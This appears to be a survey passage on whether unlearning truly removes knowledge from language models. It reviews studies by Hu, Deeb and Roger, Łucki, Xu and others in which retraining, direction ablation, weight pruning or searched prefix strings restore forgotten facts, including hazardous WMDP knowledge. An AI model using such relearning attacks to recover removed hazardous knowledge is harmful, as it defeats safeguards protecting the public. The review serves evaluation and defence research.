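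Models also recover quickly when retrained on harmless forget sets. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, made the open model Yi-6B forget a collection of research abstracts and computer code. One of their methods was gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions on the retain set. It lowered accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to between 66.2% and 71.0%, depending on the learning rate. Retraining for one pass through the forget set brought accuracy back to about 77%.

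In a harder version, Xu and colleagues sent the model 100 unlearning requests in a row. Plain gradient ascent lowered accuracy to 16.8%, and retraining raised it to 80.8%, higher than its original level. They suggest that unlearning followed by retraining may improve a model's representations. A simpler explanation is that they measured accuracy on the same material they used for retraining, so the model learned some of it better than before.

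### Related text without the answers

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) designed the experiments in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* to rule out new learning as an explanation for recovery. They retrained unlearned models on text that has some connection to the forget set but doesn't answer the test questions, and called the effect benign relearning. They assumed that whoever does the retraining has neither the original model nor the full forget set, like somebody who has downloaded open weights or uses a company's fine-tuning service.

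In their cleanest experiment, Hu and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, on the invented authors in TOFU and used gradient ascent to make it forget ten of them. They then retrained it on questions and answers that mention only one book by each author, and tested whether it could name the author's other books. One of these authors, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, wrote *Promise by the Seine* and *Le Petit Sultan*. When asked to continue a sentence about his famous books, the unlearned model produced "Tensor Law". After 30 steps of retraining on text that names only *Promise by the Seine*, it produced "Le Petit Sultan".

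Hu and colleagues used a control to check that the missing title can't be inferred from the other one. They took a Phi-1.5 model that had never seen any of the invented authors and fine-tuned it on the same retraining text. It named none of the missing books after 30, 48 or 60 steps, while the unlearned model succeeded in 40%, 30% and 20% of the tests. The titles are held-out facts, which the retraining data neither contains nor implies, so the unlearned model must have kept them in its weights.

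The success rate was higher, above 70%, after lighter unlearning. It fell with longer retraining because the model began to copy the text it was retraining on. At 48 steps, the model gave Al-Kuwaiti's other book as "Promise by the River Algiers". Measuring only at the end of a long run would therefore underestimate how much the model retained. The scoring also counts near misses, such as "The Whispering Heart" for *The Whisper of Hearts*, as failures.

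In a second experiment, Hu and colleagues made Llama-2-7B forget the Harry Potter novels, then retrained it on passages from them, leaving out every sentence that contains "Hermione" or "Granger". Before the retraining, the model answered "Emily" to a question about the character who campaigns for house-elves. Afterwards it answered "Hermione Granger", and it passed more than 70% of such tests if the unlearning had been light. However, "Hermione Granger" was the right answer to all ten test questions, so a model that had recovered only the name, and gave it in reply to any question about Hogwarts, would have passed every test. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the name survived unlearning, but weaker evidence that the facts about the character did.

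For hazardous knowledge, they built the retraining text from public articles and background paragraphs written by GPT-4, and filtered out any answers. They then asked the models 70 WMDP questions without the multiple-choice options, and GPT-4 graded the replies from 1 to 10. The original Zephyr-7B scored 5.92. Unlearning with LoRA adapters lowered this to 1.67 with gradient ascent, 1.09 with gradient difference and 1 with NPO. Retraining raised the three scores to 5.2, 5.2 and 5.08, so each model regained 83% to 85% of the points it had lost.

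These shares probably overstate how much knowledge the models recovered. The unlearned models often wrote gibberish, and a grader will give a fluent, relevant reply more than the minimum score even if it contains little specialist information. Retraining on almost any well-written text could have produced part of the score increase.

RMU was an exception in these experiments. Hu and colleagues could easily restore an RMU model's multiple-choice answers, especially if they knew which layer RMU had altered, but they could not get it to complete sentences on the forgotten subject. Łucki and colleagues also report only multiple-choice scores for RMU. A recovered share of 0.94 on WMDP therefore means that the model can again tell right answers from wrong ones, but not necessarily that it can explain the subject.

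According to Hu and colleagues, benign relearning happens because the gradient ascent and NPO losses lower the probability of each token given the tokens before it but don't remove the association between one part of a text and the next. If the model can produce the beginning of a text again, it may then produce the rest.

Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to memorise strings of common English first names, then made it unlearn some of them. The pair "Anthony Mark" appeared several times in the unlearned strings, and after unlearning the model never produced it. They then retrained the model on the same strings cut off at "Anthony", so that it never saw "Mark" during retraining. The table shows how often the retrained model produced the whole pair.

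| Retraining steps | Pair appeared once | Pair appeared 3 times | Pair appeared 5 times | Pair appeared 7 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

A strong association recovered completely within 17 steps, while one that the model had been trained on only once didn't recover at all. If real knowledge behaves the same way, facts that appear in thousands of documents will be the easiest to restore. However, these associations were memorized strings of names, which are very different from real knowledge.

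### Text on other subjects

In Łucki and colleagues' best-known result, they fine-tuned the RMU model on ten examples from the retain set, which by definition doesn't overlap with the forget set. This raised the model's score to 61.6%, a recovered share of 0.92, and lowered its MMLU score by less than two points. A thousand examples restored the original score for all three methods. For NPO, ten retain examples restored more of the score than five forget examples did, which suggests that the number of examples mattered more than where they came from.

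The ten examples are not entirely unrelated to the hazardous knowledge, although Łucki and colleagues describe them that way. The biology retain set consists of general biology, and for the NPO and DPO models they turned it into multiple-choice questions like those in WMDP. But ten pieces of general biology contain even fewer of WMDP's answers than five abstracts from the forget set, so new learning is an even less plausible explanation for the recovery here.

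Tests without any training support the same interpretation. For each layer, Łucki and colleagues computed the difference between the original and unlearned models' average activations on forget-set questions, then removed the direction of that difference from the unlearned model's activations while it ran. This method, called direction ablation, raised the RMU model to 64.7%, slightly above the original, and the DPO and NPO models to 50.7% and 45.1%. When they found the directions without using the original model, the RMU model reached at most 54.6%.

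Deleting 0.9% of the RMU model's weights had a similar effect, raising its accuracy to 54.0%. Adding text found by an automated search before the question raised it to 53.9%. Li and colleagues' own jailbreak search had failed, which Łucki and colleagues attribute to the noise that RMU adds to the activations, which misleads the standard search. With some of these prefixes the model could hold a conversation again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. Reading answers from the model's intermediate layers gave only 31.8% accuracy, in line with the weak results of Li and colleagues' probes.

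### Sentence form and topic

If retraining on general biology brings back specialised biology, the shared subject may be the reason. Hu and colleagues found some support for this in an experiment with names. Ordinary English text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair "Anthony Mark" in 100% of tests, compared with 20% for a list of women's names and 9% for gibberish. However, Japanese text ending in "Anthony" also restored the pair in only 9% of tests. The English text shared its language with the forgotten material as well as the word.

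BLUR, a 2025 benchmark by several of the same researchers, tested the effect of topic more systematically by ranking retraining texts by their relevance to the forgotten material. For Harry Potter trivia, the most relevant text described Harry Potter, the next covered wizards and magic in general, and the least relevant was "lorem ipsum", the mock Latin used as filler in printing. Models recovered more when the retraining text was more relevant.

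In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found two flaws in this comparison. BLUR gave each model one pass through its retraining text, but the texts differed in length, so a model with a longer text received more updates. Recovery also rose and fell during retraining, so the ranking depended on when it was measured. Yoon and colleagues gave every text the same number of steps (4 to 30, depending on the benchmark), measured recovery after each step and reported the highest score. Most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, lorem ipsum restored about as much as text about Harry Potter.

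Their score measures how much the model's answers overlap with the original model's, and this overlap rises whenever a damaged model starts writing normal sentences again. Some of the recovery after fine-tuning on lorem ipsum may therefore be only a return to normal sentences. Still, the correction to BLUR's method is sound, and it removes most of the evidence that the topic of the training data determines recovery.

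Yoon and colleagues propose that similarity of sentence form matters more. They measure it by counting the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another, the Levenshtein distance. If $d$ is this distance and $n$ is the length of the longer string, the similarity is

$$1 - \frac{d}{n}.$$

Turning "cat" into "cart" takes one insertion, and the longer word has four letters, so their similarity is $1 - 1/4 = 0.75$. The measure does not take meaning into account.

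To separate form from topic, they took a Llama-2-7B model that had learned about TOFU's authors and made it forget ten of them. The test questions gave an author's place and date of birth and asked for the full name. One retraining set contained other questions about the forgotten authors, such as the city where Al-Kuwaiti was born. The other contained questions asking for full names, in much the same words as the test, but about authors the model was supposed to remember. The average similarity to the test questions was 0.23 for the same-topic set and 0.45 for the same-form set.

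Retraining on the set with the same form restored more names than retraining on the set with the same topic, under all three unlearning methods (gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB). After 50 steps of gradient ascent, no amount of retraining on the same-topic set restored any names, while the same-form set restored them within a few updates. SCRUB trains a model to diverge from the original model's predictions on the forget set and match them on the retain set. It suppressed the names sooner than the other methods, but retraining on the same-form set restored them completely.

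This failure is surprising because the questions about the forgotten authors contain their names, so the retraining text showed the model the right answers. Word order may be part of the reason. A sentence that says where Al-Kuwaiti was born gives the name first and the city second, whereas the test gives the city and asks for the name. Language models learn to predict later words from earlier ones, so this retraining didn't train the model to produce the name from the city. Same-topic sentences that end in the name would be a stronger comparison. The experiment is convincing evidence that form can restore a fact without any shared topic, but weaker evidence that topic contributes little.

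Two measurements inside the unlearned model help explain the result. For each set of text, Yoon and colleagues averaged the model's activations at the last token, and also averaged the gradients, which give the direction in which training on that text would move the weights. They compared the sets by cosine similarity,

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert},$$

which is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. On both measures, the set with the same form was much closer to the forgotten questions than the set with the same topic. Retraining on questions about other authors' names therefore moves the weights in much the same direction as retraining on the forgotten questions themselves. The comparison rests on two retraining sets and three unlearning methods, which is a small sample for a general rule.

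Their stronger evidence is that unlearning suppressed the stock phrases in answers more than the names. A TOFU answer consists of a stock phrase, such as "The full name of the author is", followed by the name. Yoon and colleagues divided the average loss on the phrase by the average loss on the name, and this ratio rose steadily during unlearning. Retraining on other authors then restores the phrase, and the name comes back with it. This agrees with Hu and colleagues' account, in which the model regains the start of a text and completes the rest from its old associations.

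The explanation suggests varying the form of the forget set before unlearning. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the questions in many ways. After gradient ascent on the rewritten set, the ratio settled near 1, and after 50 steps of unlearning no names returned during retraining. A combined score on the remaining invented authors was higher, at 0.31 instead of 0.16. But the rewriting halved the similarity between the unlearned questions and the retraining set, from 0.45 to 0.22, so the same retraining text became a weaker test. The result doesn't establish that the names are gone, since a different text might still bring them back.

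The format of the training data may also explain part of the recovery from ten examples, because Łucki and colleagues both retrained and tested their NPO and DPO models on multiple-choice questions. Format can't explain the RMU model's recovery, which was the largest, because they retrained that model on plain text. The ablation test showed that RMU's damage lay largely along one direction in the activations of each altered layer, and a few updates may be enough to undo it whatever the format of the text.

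### Four regimes of forgetting

Retraining doesn't always succeed. Xu and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, classify the outcomes by whether the ability comes back and whether unlearning has ruined the model in general. Write $E(\theta, T)$ for the score of a model with weights $\theta$ on a task $T$, and let $\theta_0$, $\theta_u$ and $\theta_r$ be the weights of the original, unlearned and retrained models. The loss after unlearning and the loss that remains after retraining are

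$$\Delta_u(T) = E(\theta_0,T) - E(\theta_u,T), \qquad \Delta_r(T) = E(\theta_0,T) - E(\theta_r,T).$$

Forgetting is catastrophic if $\Delta_u$ is large on both the retain task and the forget task, and reversible if $\Delta_r$ on the forget task is close to zero. The recovered share on the forget task is $1 - \Delta_r/\Delta_u$, so it is close to 1 when forgetting is reversible. These two distinctions give four regimes, and developers want forgetting that is irreversible and non-catastrophic.

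The table shows results for Yi-6B on abstracts and code, in percent. The original model scored 78.9 on the forget set and 65.5 on the retain set. Xu and colleagues sent 100 unlearning requests in the gradient-ascent runs and 50 in the runs with WAGLE, a method that finds the weights with the most influence on the forget set and changes only those. The last column shows how far the model's activations on the forget set had moved before any retraining.

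| Unlearning method | Retraining text | Forget set, unlearned → retrained | Retain set, unlearned → retrained | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, low learning rate | Forget set | 16.8 → 80.8 | 14.4 → 65.2 | 9.6 |
| Gradient ascent, medium learning rate | Forget set | 9.1 → 80.0 | 6.2 → 65.0 | 11.5 |
| Gradient ascent, high learning rate | Forget set | 0.0 → 2.1 | 0.0 → 1.8 | 133.2 |
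| WAGLE | Retain set | 37.8 → 46.9 | 55.9 → 58.3 | 11.8 |
| WAGLE, higher learning rate | Unrelated text | 27.8 → 31.5 | 51.4 → 53.5 | 26.0 |

The first two rows show catastrophic but reversible forgetting. The retain-set scores also returned to normal, even though the scores after unlearning made it look as if gradient ascent had destroyed the model. The third row shows catastrophic and irreversible forgetting, which left the model unable to do anything useful. Single unlearning requests usually led to reversible, non-catastrophic forgetting.

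The boundaries between the regimes are loose, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that precise thresholds are hard to set. They cite a run with six NPO requests as an example of reversible, non-catastrophic forgetting. In that run, accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 71.6%, and it did not recover with retraining, which left it at 71.2%. The run fits that label only because the loss was small to begin with.

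To see what separates the recoverable models from the ruined ones, they compared activations and weights before and after unlearning, in four ways.

- PCA similarity uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. It is the cosine between the main direction before unlearning and the main direction afterwards.
- PCA shift measures how far the average activation has moved in the plane of the original model's two main directions. Averaging this distance over all layers gives the figure in the table.
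- Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, runs from 0 to 1 and is high if a layer still treats the same inputs as similar to one another.
- Fisher information averages the squared gradient for each weight, which shows how sensitive the model's predictions are to that weight.

After a single unlearning request, all four measures had hardly changed. After 100 requests at a low learning rate, they changed moderately and returned to near their old values with retraining. At the high learning rate, they stayed far from their old values even after retraining, and the average distance fell only from 133.2 to 104.6. Xu and colleagues argue that the distance is useful because it separates the two cases before any retraining, when accuracy is very low in both.

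The distance does separate them in the gradient-ascent runs, but those distances, about 10 and 133, are far apart, so the WAGLE runs are a more demanding test. The first WAGLE model had moved by 11.8, almost the same as the gradient-ascent model that recovered completely, but its recovered share was only 0.22. The most likely reason is that the gradient-ascent model was retrained on the forget set and the WAGLE model only on retain data. Xu and colleagues claim that the distance predicts recovery only when the retraining text and budget are the same, and these figures support that restriction.

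Other common checks did worse. An attack that tries to tell whether text was in the training data scored 70.8 against the original model and 74.5 after the high-learning-rate run and retraining, even though the retrained model's accuracy was about 2%. In the reversible, catastrophic regime, jailbreaks, worked examples in the prompt and storing the weights at lower precision all failed to bring the knowledge back, but retraining did. Failing to extract knowledge with these methods is therefore weak evidence that it is gone.

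Xu and colleagues explain the shortage of irreversible, non-catastrophic forgetting by the way changes to different layers combine. Take a network of two layers with weights $W_1$ and $W_2$, ignore the neurons' activation functions, and let unlearning add $E_1$ and $E_2$. For an input $x$, the output becomes

$$(W_2 + E_2)(W_1 + E_1)x = W_2W_1x + E_2W_1x + W_2E_1x + E_2E_1x.$$

If each change is about 1% of the size of the weights, the two middle terms are each about 1% of the original output and the last is about 0.01%. Accuracy can still fall sharply, because a small change near the output is enough to alter the top-ranked token, but the earlier layers are almost intact and a little retraining restores accuracy. If each change is half the size of the weights, the last term reaches about 25% of the original output, and a real model has dozens of layers whose changes multiply together. By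 then, the layers that also support the model's other knowledge have changed too much to be useful.

This account explains both common outcomes, since weak updates leave the knowledge in place and strong ones remove everything else too. But it is an intuition about the size of changes, and it doesn't prove that a well-aimed, moderate change must fail. WAGLE aims its changes, and its two runs are the closest that Xu and colleagues came to the result developers want. They saw similar behaviour in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B after retraining on unrelated text.

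The WAGLE models still lost 9.6 and 14.1 points on the retain set, a large loss for unlearning that is meant to spare the rest of the model. Their recovery test was also easier, because the retraining text contained none of the forget set, while in the main experiments a tenth of that set was enough to restore performance. Xu and colleagues call the result "seemingly irreversible", and retraining on a small part of the forget set would test that claim.

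## Was the knowledge still there, or did the retraining teach it again?

If a tester retrains an unlearned model on the forget set and then asks it questions about that set, a good score may only show that the model can learn. Counting the training steps until the ability returns doesn't settle whether the knowledge was still there, because nobody knows how many steps a model that had really lost the information would need (Deeb and Roger, 2024, *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*).

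*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edited a model so that it stopped completing a secret string, then trained it on the secret, which came back within one to three steps. When it instead trained the edited model on background text from the same domain, without the secret, the secret's probability stayed below 0.0026 for all fifty steps. The paper treats the return in a single step as proof that the secret was still there, and a probe on the edited model supports this. But the paper gives no step count for a model that never learned the secret, which might also pick up one short string within a few steps.

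A tester can distinguish knowledge that survived unlearning from knowledge that the retraining taught again by testing only on facts left out of the retraining, or by giving the same retraining to a model that was never trained on those facts and comparing the two.

### Testing on held-out facts

Deeb and Roger begin with a strict definition of removal. Take a question whose answer is practically impossible to guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $\theta$ the weights after the original training, and $U$ the unlearning method. The method has removed the information if

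$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity tells you about another. If the organisation had been founded in 1949 and all the training documents had given that date, the unlearned weights should not be predictably different. The definition doesn't apply to what general knowledge makes obvious, for example that the organisation isn't a million years old.

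Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They split the forget set at random into a retraining part, $T$, and a held-out part, $V$, and unlearn both. The attacker gets the unlearned weights and the facts in $T$, and tries to recover the facts in $V$. The best unlearning method is the one that minimises

$$\max_{\text{Attack}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(V,T)}\left[\text{Accuracy}_V\left(\text{Attack}_T\left(U_{T\cup V}(\theta)\right)\right)\right],$$

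which is the accuracy on the held-out facts under the strongest attack, averaged over random splits. The attack they study is simply fine-tuning on $T$.

Two of their facts show why this could work. Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975, and Pac-Man came out in 1980. Suppose the retraining part contains the first fact and the held-out part contains the second. Knowing the first doesn't help anyone work out the second. If unlearning left both dates in the weights and only made the model bad at answering questions of this kind, retraining on the first should undo some of that general damage and bring back the second. If the dates are gone, the model can only guess when Pac-Man came out.

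The design fails if the model can infer the held-out facts from the retraining facts, because the retraining would then teach the answers. Deeb and Roger used four datasets that address this problem in different ways.

| Dataset | Contents | Source of the model's knowledge | How the parts are kept independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Major events of the 20th century and their years | Original training | Unrelated events, split at random |
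| MMLU | School and university questions | Original training | Groups of subjects with little overlap |
| WMDP-Deduped | 785 of WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions | Original training | Near-duplicates and skill questions filtered out |
| Random Birthdays | Random names with random birth years | Fine-tuning before the test | Random by construction |

WMDP needed filtering because many of its questions depend on the same information. The filter was so strict that most of the questions it removed were probably fine. Each test used 628 questions for retraining and held out 157.

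They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, and tested three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU, and random incorrect answer, which trains the model on sentences stating each wrong answer to a question. They chose the strength of each method so that accuracy on retained material fell by no more than 5%. They ran the unlearning on plain sentences that GPT-4o had written from the questions, and used the multiple-choice versions for retraining and testing, so a method could not succeed by making the model fail at one format.

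Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates and up to six passes through the retraining questions, and kept the best score on the held-out questions. Choosing the settings this way slightly favours the attacker, which is reasonable in a worst-case test. They averaged the results over two splits and estimated the statistical uncertainty at no more than about 5.5 points.

RMU and gradient difference lowered accuracy a good deal, and random incorrect answer lowered it less. On the three datasets of facts from the original training, retraining then brought accuracy on the held-out facts back to at least 88% of the original model's for all three methods. This recovery doesn't seem to be only a result of the retain loss limiting how much the methods removed, because retraining still restored most of the dates when Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong on the Years dataset that accuracy on retained material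 fell to 25%. They also recovered most of the lost accuracy in the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had published.

This is much better evidence than recovery after retraining on the forget set, since 628 facts about other things can't teach a model the 157 it is tested on. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports a similar result across subjects. Fine-tuning unlearned models on forget-set material from one of WMDP's subjects, biology or cybersecurity, also restored their knowledge of the other, and biology texts are unlikely to contain the answers to questions about computer security.

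Deeb and Roger's design is weak in that they checked independence directly only for Random Birthdays. For the other three datasets, they had no model that had never been trained on the facts. Even if the held-out facts are independent of the retraining facts, they may depend on other facts the model has retained. Juan Carlos became king two days after Franco died, so a model that retains the date of Franco's death can infer the date of the accession without having retained it as a separate fact. Inferences like this probably account for some of the recovered accuracy, but they are unlikely to explain near-complete recovery on three such different datasets.

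### What the figure of 88% measures

Deeb and Roger calculate a recovery rate, which is different from the recovered share:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after the same retraining}}.$$

Giving the original model the same retraining is a sensible precaution, because practice with the question format may raise its score too. The formula leaves out the unlearned model's score before retraining, which can make a large difference.

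Suppose a model has learned the birth years of 500 people with random names. A tester retrains it on 400 of these birth years and tests it on the other 100 using multiple-choice questions with four options. The original model gets 75 right both before and after retraining. The table shows three invented outcomes for an unlearned model.

| What unlearning did | Right after unlearning | Right after retraining | Recovery rate | Recovered share |
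|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hid the years | 25 | 66 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Removed the years | 25 | 25 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Barely changed anything | 65 | 66 | 0.88 | 0.10 |

A model with no knowledge of the years still has a recovery rate of a third, because it guesses a quarter of the answers correctly. The rate also doesn't depend on whether unlearning hid most of the years or did almost nothing. The random-incorrect-answer method lowered accuracy the least, so part of its high recovery rate may come from ability that it never suppressed.

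The recovery rate is still a reasonable choice for Deeb and Roger's question of how much information an attacker ends up with, because information that unlearning never touched is just as available to an attacker as information that it hid. But recovering 88% of the original accuracy doesn't mean that 88% of the lost accuracy came back, and for some combinations of scores the two figures differ widely.

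Later papers use the same test with other measures. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) reports the difference between accuracy after retraining and accuracy after unlearning, which would be 41, 0 and 1 points in the example. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that this difference is hard to interpret if the methods start from different accuracies. It therefore also compares methods at moments in training when their accuracy after unlearning is nearly the same.

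### Facts learned in fine-tuning

The Random Birthdays dataset gave a different result. Llama 3 had never seen the names, so Deeb and Roger first fine-tuned it on them. The recovery rate was again high for RMU, but it was below 35% for gradient difference and random incorrect answer.

This is close to what a model with no knowledge of the birthdays would achieve. Deeb and Roger ran the same retraining on a Llama 3 that had never learned them, and it reached at most 31.2% on the held-out names. If the original model got nine out of ten right, that is a recovery rate of about 0.35. The 31.2% is also compatible with guessing, since it equals 49 right answers out of 157 and guessing would give about 39. The best of many runs could easily exceed guessing by that much through luck.

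Deeb and Roger conclude that tests on fine-tuned facts may make unlearning look more robust than it is for knowledge from the original training. They suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse, as Jain and colleagues found in small models. If they are right, this is a problem for TOFU and every other benchmark that uses invented facts, because those facts may be easier to remove than the knowledge developers worry about. Deeb and Roger have only one dataset of this kind, though, and leave the general question to later work.

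The result is also sensitive to small flaws in the dataset. In an earlier version of the paper, a few names in Random Birthdays accidentally appeared more than once with different birth years, and retraining did recover the information. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for the same two methods. It isn't clear why a few duplicates mattered so much.

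A low recovery rate is informative only if the test can find hidden facts of this kind. To check, Deeb and Roger built a model in which they knew the birthdays were hidden. They taught it the birthdays while changing only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. Then they applied gradient difference while changing only the second half, which left everything stored in the first half in place. The retain set was other people's birthdays, so the model had to hide particular people's birthdays while still answering questions about the others. Accuracy fell to 35% on the forget set and 82% on the retain set. Retraining quickly brought the forget set back to 83%, a recovered share of 0.76.

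The test can therefore detect birthdays that are hidden separately for each person, which makes it more plausible that the low recovery rates reflect removal. It can still miss some hidden knowledge. For example, Deeb and Roger describe a method that hides each fact in a different part of the network, so that undoing the damage to one fact wouldn't help with the others. A low score on held-out facts is therefore only weak evidence that the information is gone, although a high score is good evidence that it was in the weights.

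A low score can also result from a weak attack or a broken model. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), retraining with SGD, the simplest optimiser, recovered nothing from any of the unlearned models, while the same attack with other optimisers worked. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), which attacked 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, warns that a collapsed model can appear to resist the attack.

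Finally, the design works only for facts. Deeb and Roger say it would be hard to split a skill such as programming into parts where learning one doesn't help with the others.

### Retraining on the retain set alone

*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) dealt with the objection by using image classifiers, which are small enough to train from scratch without the forgotten pictures for every comparison. The experiments mainly used ResNet-18, a standard network with about 11 million weights, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 5,000 training pictures per class.

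They set a clear standard for success. Let $A'$ be the retraining procedure, $D_R$ the retain set, and $S$ a sample of the forget set that the attacker may have. The unlearned model passes if

$$\text{Accuracy}_F\left(A'(\theta_{unlearned}, D_R \cup S)\right) \le \text{Accuracy}_F\left(A'(\theta_{never}, D_R \cup S)\right),$$

where the accuracy is measured on the forgotten pictures outside $S$, and $\theta_{never}$ are the weights of the never-trained model. In words, the forgotten pictures should be no easier to relearn than they would be to learn for the first time.

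Siddiqui and colleagues used a forget set of 500 aeroplane pictures, chosen because classifiers are least likely to get them right without having trained on them. A classifier recognises an ordinary picture of an aeroplane whether or not it has seen that picture before. With typical or randomly chosen pictures, a model that had never trained on them therefore scored almost perfectly from the start, and a recovery test could not have revealed anything. The odd pictures are similar to isolated facts about an invented author, which nobody can work out from other facts.

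They then retrained for ten passes with $S$ empty, so the model saw only the retain set. Several unlearning methods had lowered accuracy on the forgotten pictures to around 50%. Retraining raised it to nearly 100% for three of them: SCRUB, random relabelling (which trains the model on random labels for the forget set), and circuit breakers, a relative of RMU that pushes the activations for forgotten material away from their original values. The never-trained model stayed just under 50%, which shows that the retain set didn't teach the model to recognise the forgotten pictures, so the information must have survived in the weights.

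An attack that predicts whether pictures were in the training data did not detect this. Its accuracy was 51.6% for SCRUB and 52.2% for the never-trained model, where chance is 50%.

When Siddiqui and colleagues replaced the retain set with pictures of the same kind that the model had never seen, retraining led to somewhat weaker recovery. This suggests that retraining on the original data pulls the weights back towards their original values.

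The contrast was smaller on Imagenette, a dataset of larger photographs, where SCRUB had unlearned little. Retraining raised SCRUB's accuracy on the forgotten pictures from 85.7% to 93.4% and lowered the never-trained model's from 67.5% to 63.5%.

### Distance in weight space

Siddiqui and colleagues then asked what distinguished the methods that resisted retraining from those that didn't. They measured the distance between the original and unlearned weights,

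$$\lVert \theta_{unlearned} - \theta_{original} \rVert_2,$$

which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights. The methods whose forgotten pictures came back most completely had moved the weights only a short distance. Methods that kept shrinking the weights while training on the retain set had moved them further, and they resisted better.

They also examined the path between the two models. For $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, they built the model with weights

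$$(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{original} + \lambda\,\theta_{unlearned}$$

and measured its accuracy. Between the original model and the never-trained one, accuracy collapsed along the way, even though both had started from the same random weights. Between the original model and the SCRUB model there was no collapse. SCRUB had apparently moved the model a short way within the same region of good solutions, so a little ordinary training was enough to bring it back.

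The distance the weights moved was the more reliable of the two measures. One method produced a deep collapse along the path without moving the weights far, and it resisted retraining less than the methods that moved them furthest. However, the most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures.

This fits what Xu and colleagues saw in Yi-6B, where models recovered if their activations had moved only a little, and the one model whose activations had moved very far was ruined. It is less clear that distance can predict recovery in language models. *Distance Is Not Enough* argues that distance alone can't, and proposes a measure of how the forget and retain data are aligned.

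Language-model experiments with a never-trained control are rarer, but they mostly agree with the image experiments. Hu and colleagues' retraining restored missing book titles only in the model that had once known them. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) describes work by Lee and colleagues, who took a model that had a capability and trained it to imitate one that had never been exposed to that capability. The trained model still regained the capability faster than the model it imitated learned it.

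The comparison with a never-trained model has to use questions that the unlearning method didn't train on. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026), many unlearned models matched the never-trained model on the phrasings used for unlearning. But on new paraphrases of the same facts, their loss was on average 2.82 lower than the never-trained model's, so they gave the facts roughly 17 times the probability.

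### How much can a test teach?

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) make the objection most thoroughly in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. They argue that many recovery tests put new information into the model, and that the results also depend on how the tester asks the questions.

Their main retraining experiment used Phi-1.5, which is older than TOFU and so can't have been trained on its 200 invented authors. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about these authors, fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, and tested it on held-out ones. Accuracy on the held-out questions improved even though the model had not been trained on their answers, presumably because the invented biographies resemble one another.

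This is a flaw in tests that assume facts about different people are independent, but Feng and colleagues plot all the accuracies between 47.5% and 60%, so the improvement was at most 12.5 points. An effect of this size could account for a recovery from 48% to 58% on such questions, but not for Siddiqui and colleagues' jump from 50% to nearly 100%, or for titles that a control model never produced.

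Feng and colleagues apply the same argument to prompts. Łucki and colleagues had restored an RMU model to about 54% on WMDP's biology questions by putting a string of 100 tokens, found by an automated search, before each question. Each token is one of about 32,000, so the string can carry

$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}.$$

Specifying the right one of four options takes 2 bits, so specifying 55% of the answers to about 1,300 questions takes

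$$1{,}300 \times \log_2 4 \times 0.55 \approx 1{,}430 \text{ bits}.$$

The string could therefore hold enough answers to explain the score. It would need to hold only 40% of the answers, which takes about 1,040 bits, because a model that knew those and guessed the rest would score 55%.

But this calculation shows only how much information the string could hold. The search used fewer than ten questions, so it had no direct access to the answers to the rest. If those answers reached the string through the unlearned model, then that model still contained them, which is what the test is meant to detect. Some information could also have come from the original model, because the search kept the unlearned model's activations close to the original's on those few questions, but it seems unlikely that hundreds of answers came that way.

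To show that a string can carry knowledge, Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on WMDP's biology questions until it had memorised them, then searched for a string on that model using seven questions. Placing the string before the questions raised the ordinary Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as evidence that the string injected knowledge, but it may instead have made a small model better at answering multiple-choice questions in general. A string found the same way on a model that hadn't memorised the answers would show which explanation is right.

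Their evidence on question format is stronger. When they compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, the original model scored 64.4%, the RMU model without the string 29.9%, and the RMU model with the string 53.9%. When the model had to produce the answer itself, the scores were 59.7%, 10.6% and 26.3%. The string therefore recovered 70% of the lost accuracy when they compared letters, but only 32% when the model wrote the answer. Fine-tuning gave a similar pattern, particularly for NPO. Accuracy came back when Feng and colleagues scored the letters, but not when they scored the probability of the answer's text.

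Feng and colleagues conclude that tests like these may overstate what the model knows. But the easier multiple-choice format is more relevant to whether the knowledge was removed, because a model that reliably picks the right letter on held-out facts must have some information about the answers, even if it can't write them out. Written answers are the better guide to what someone could get out of the model.

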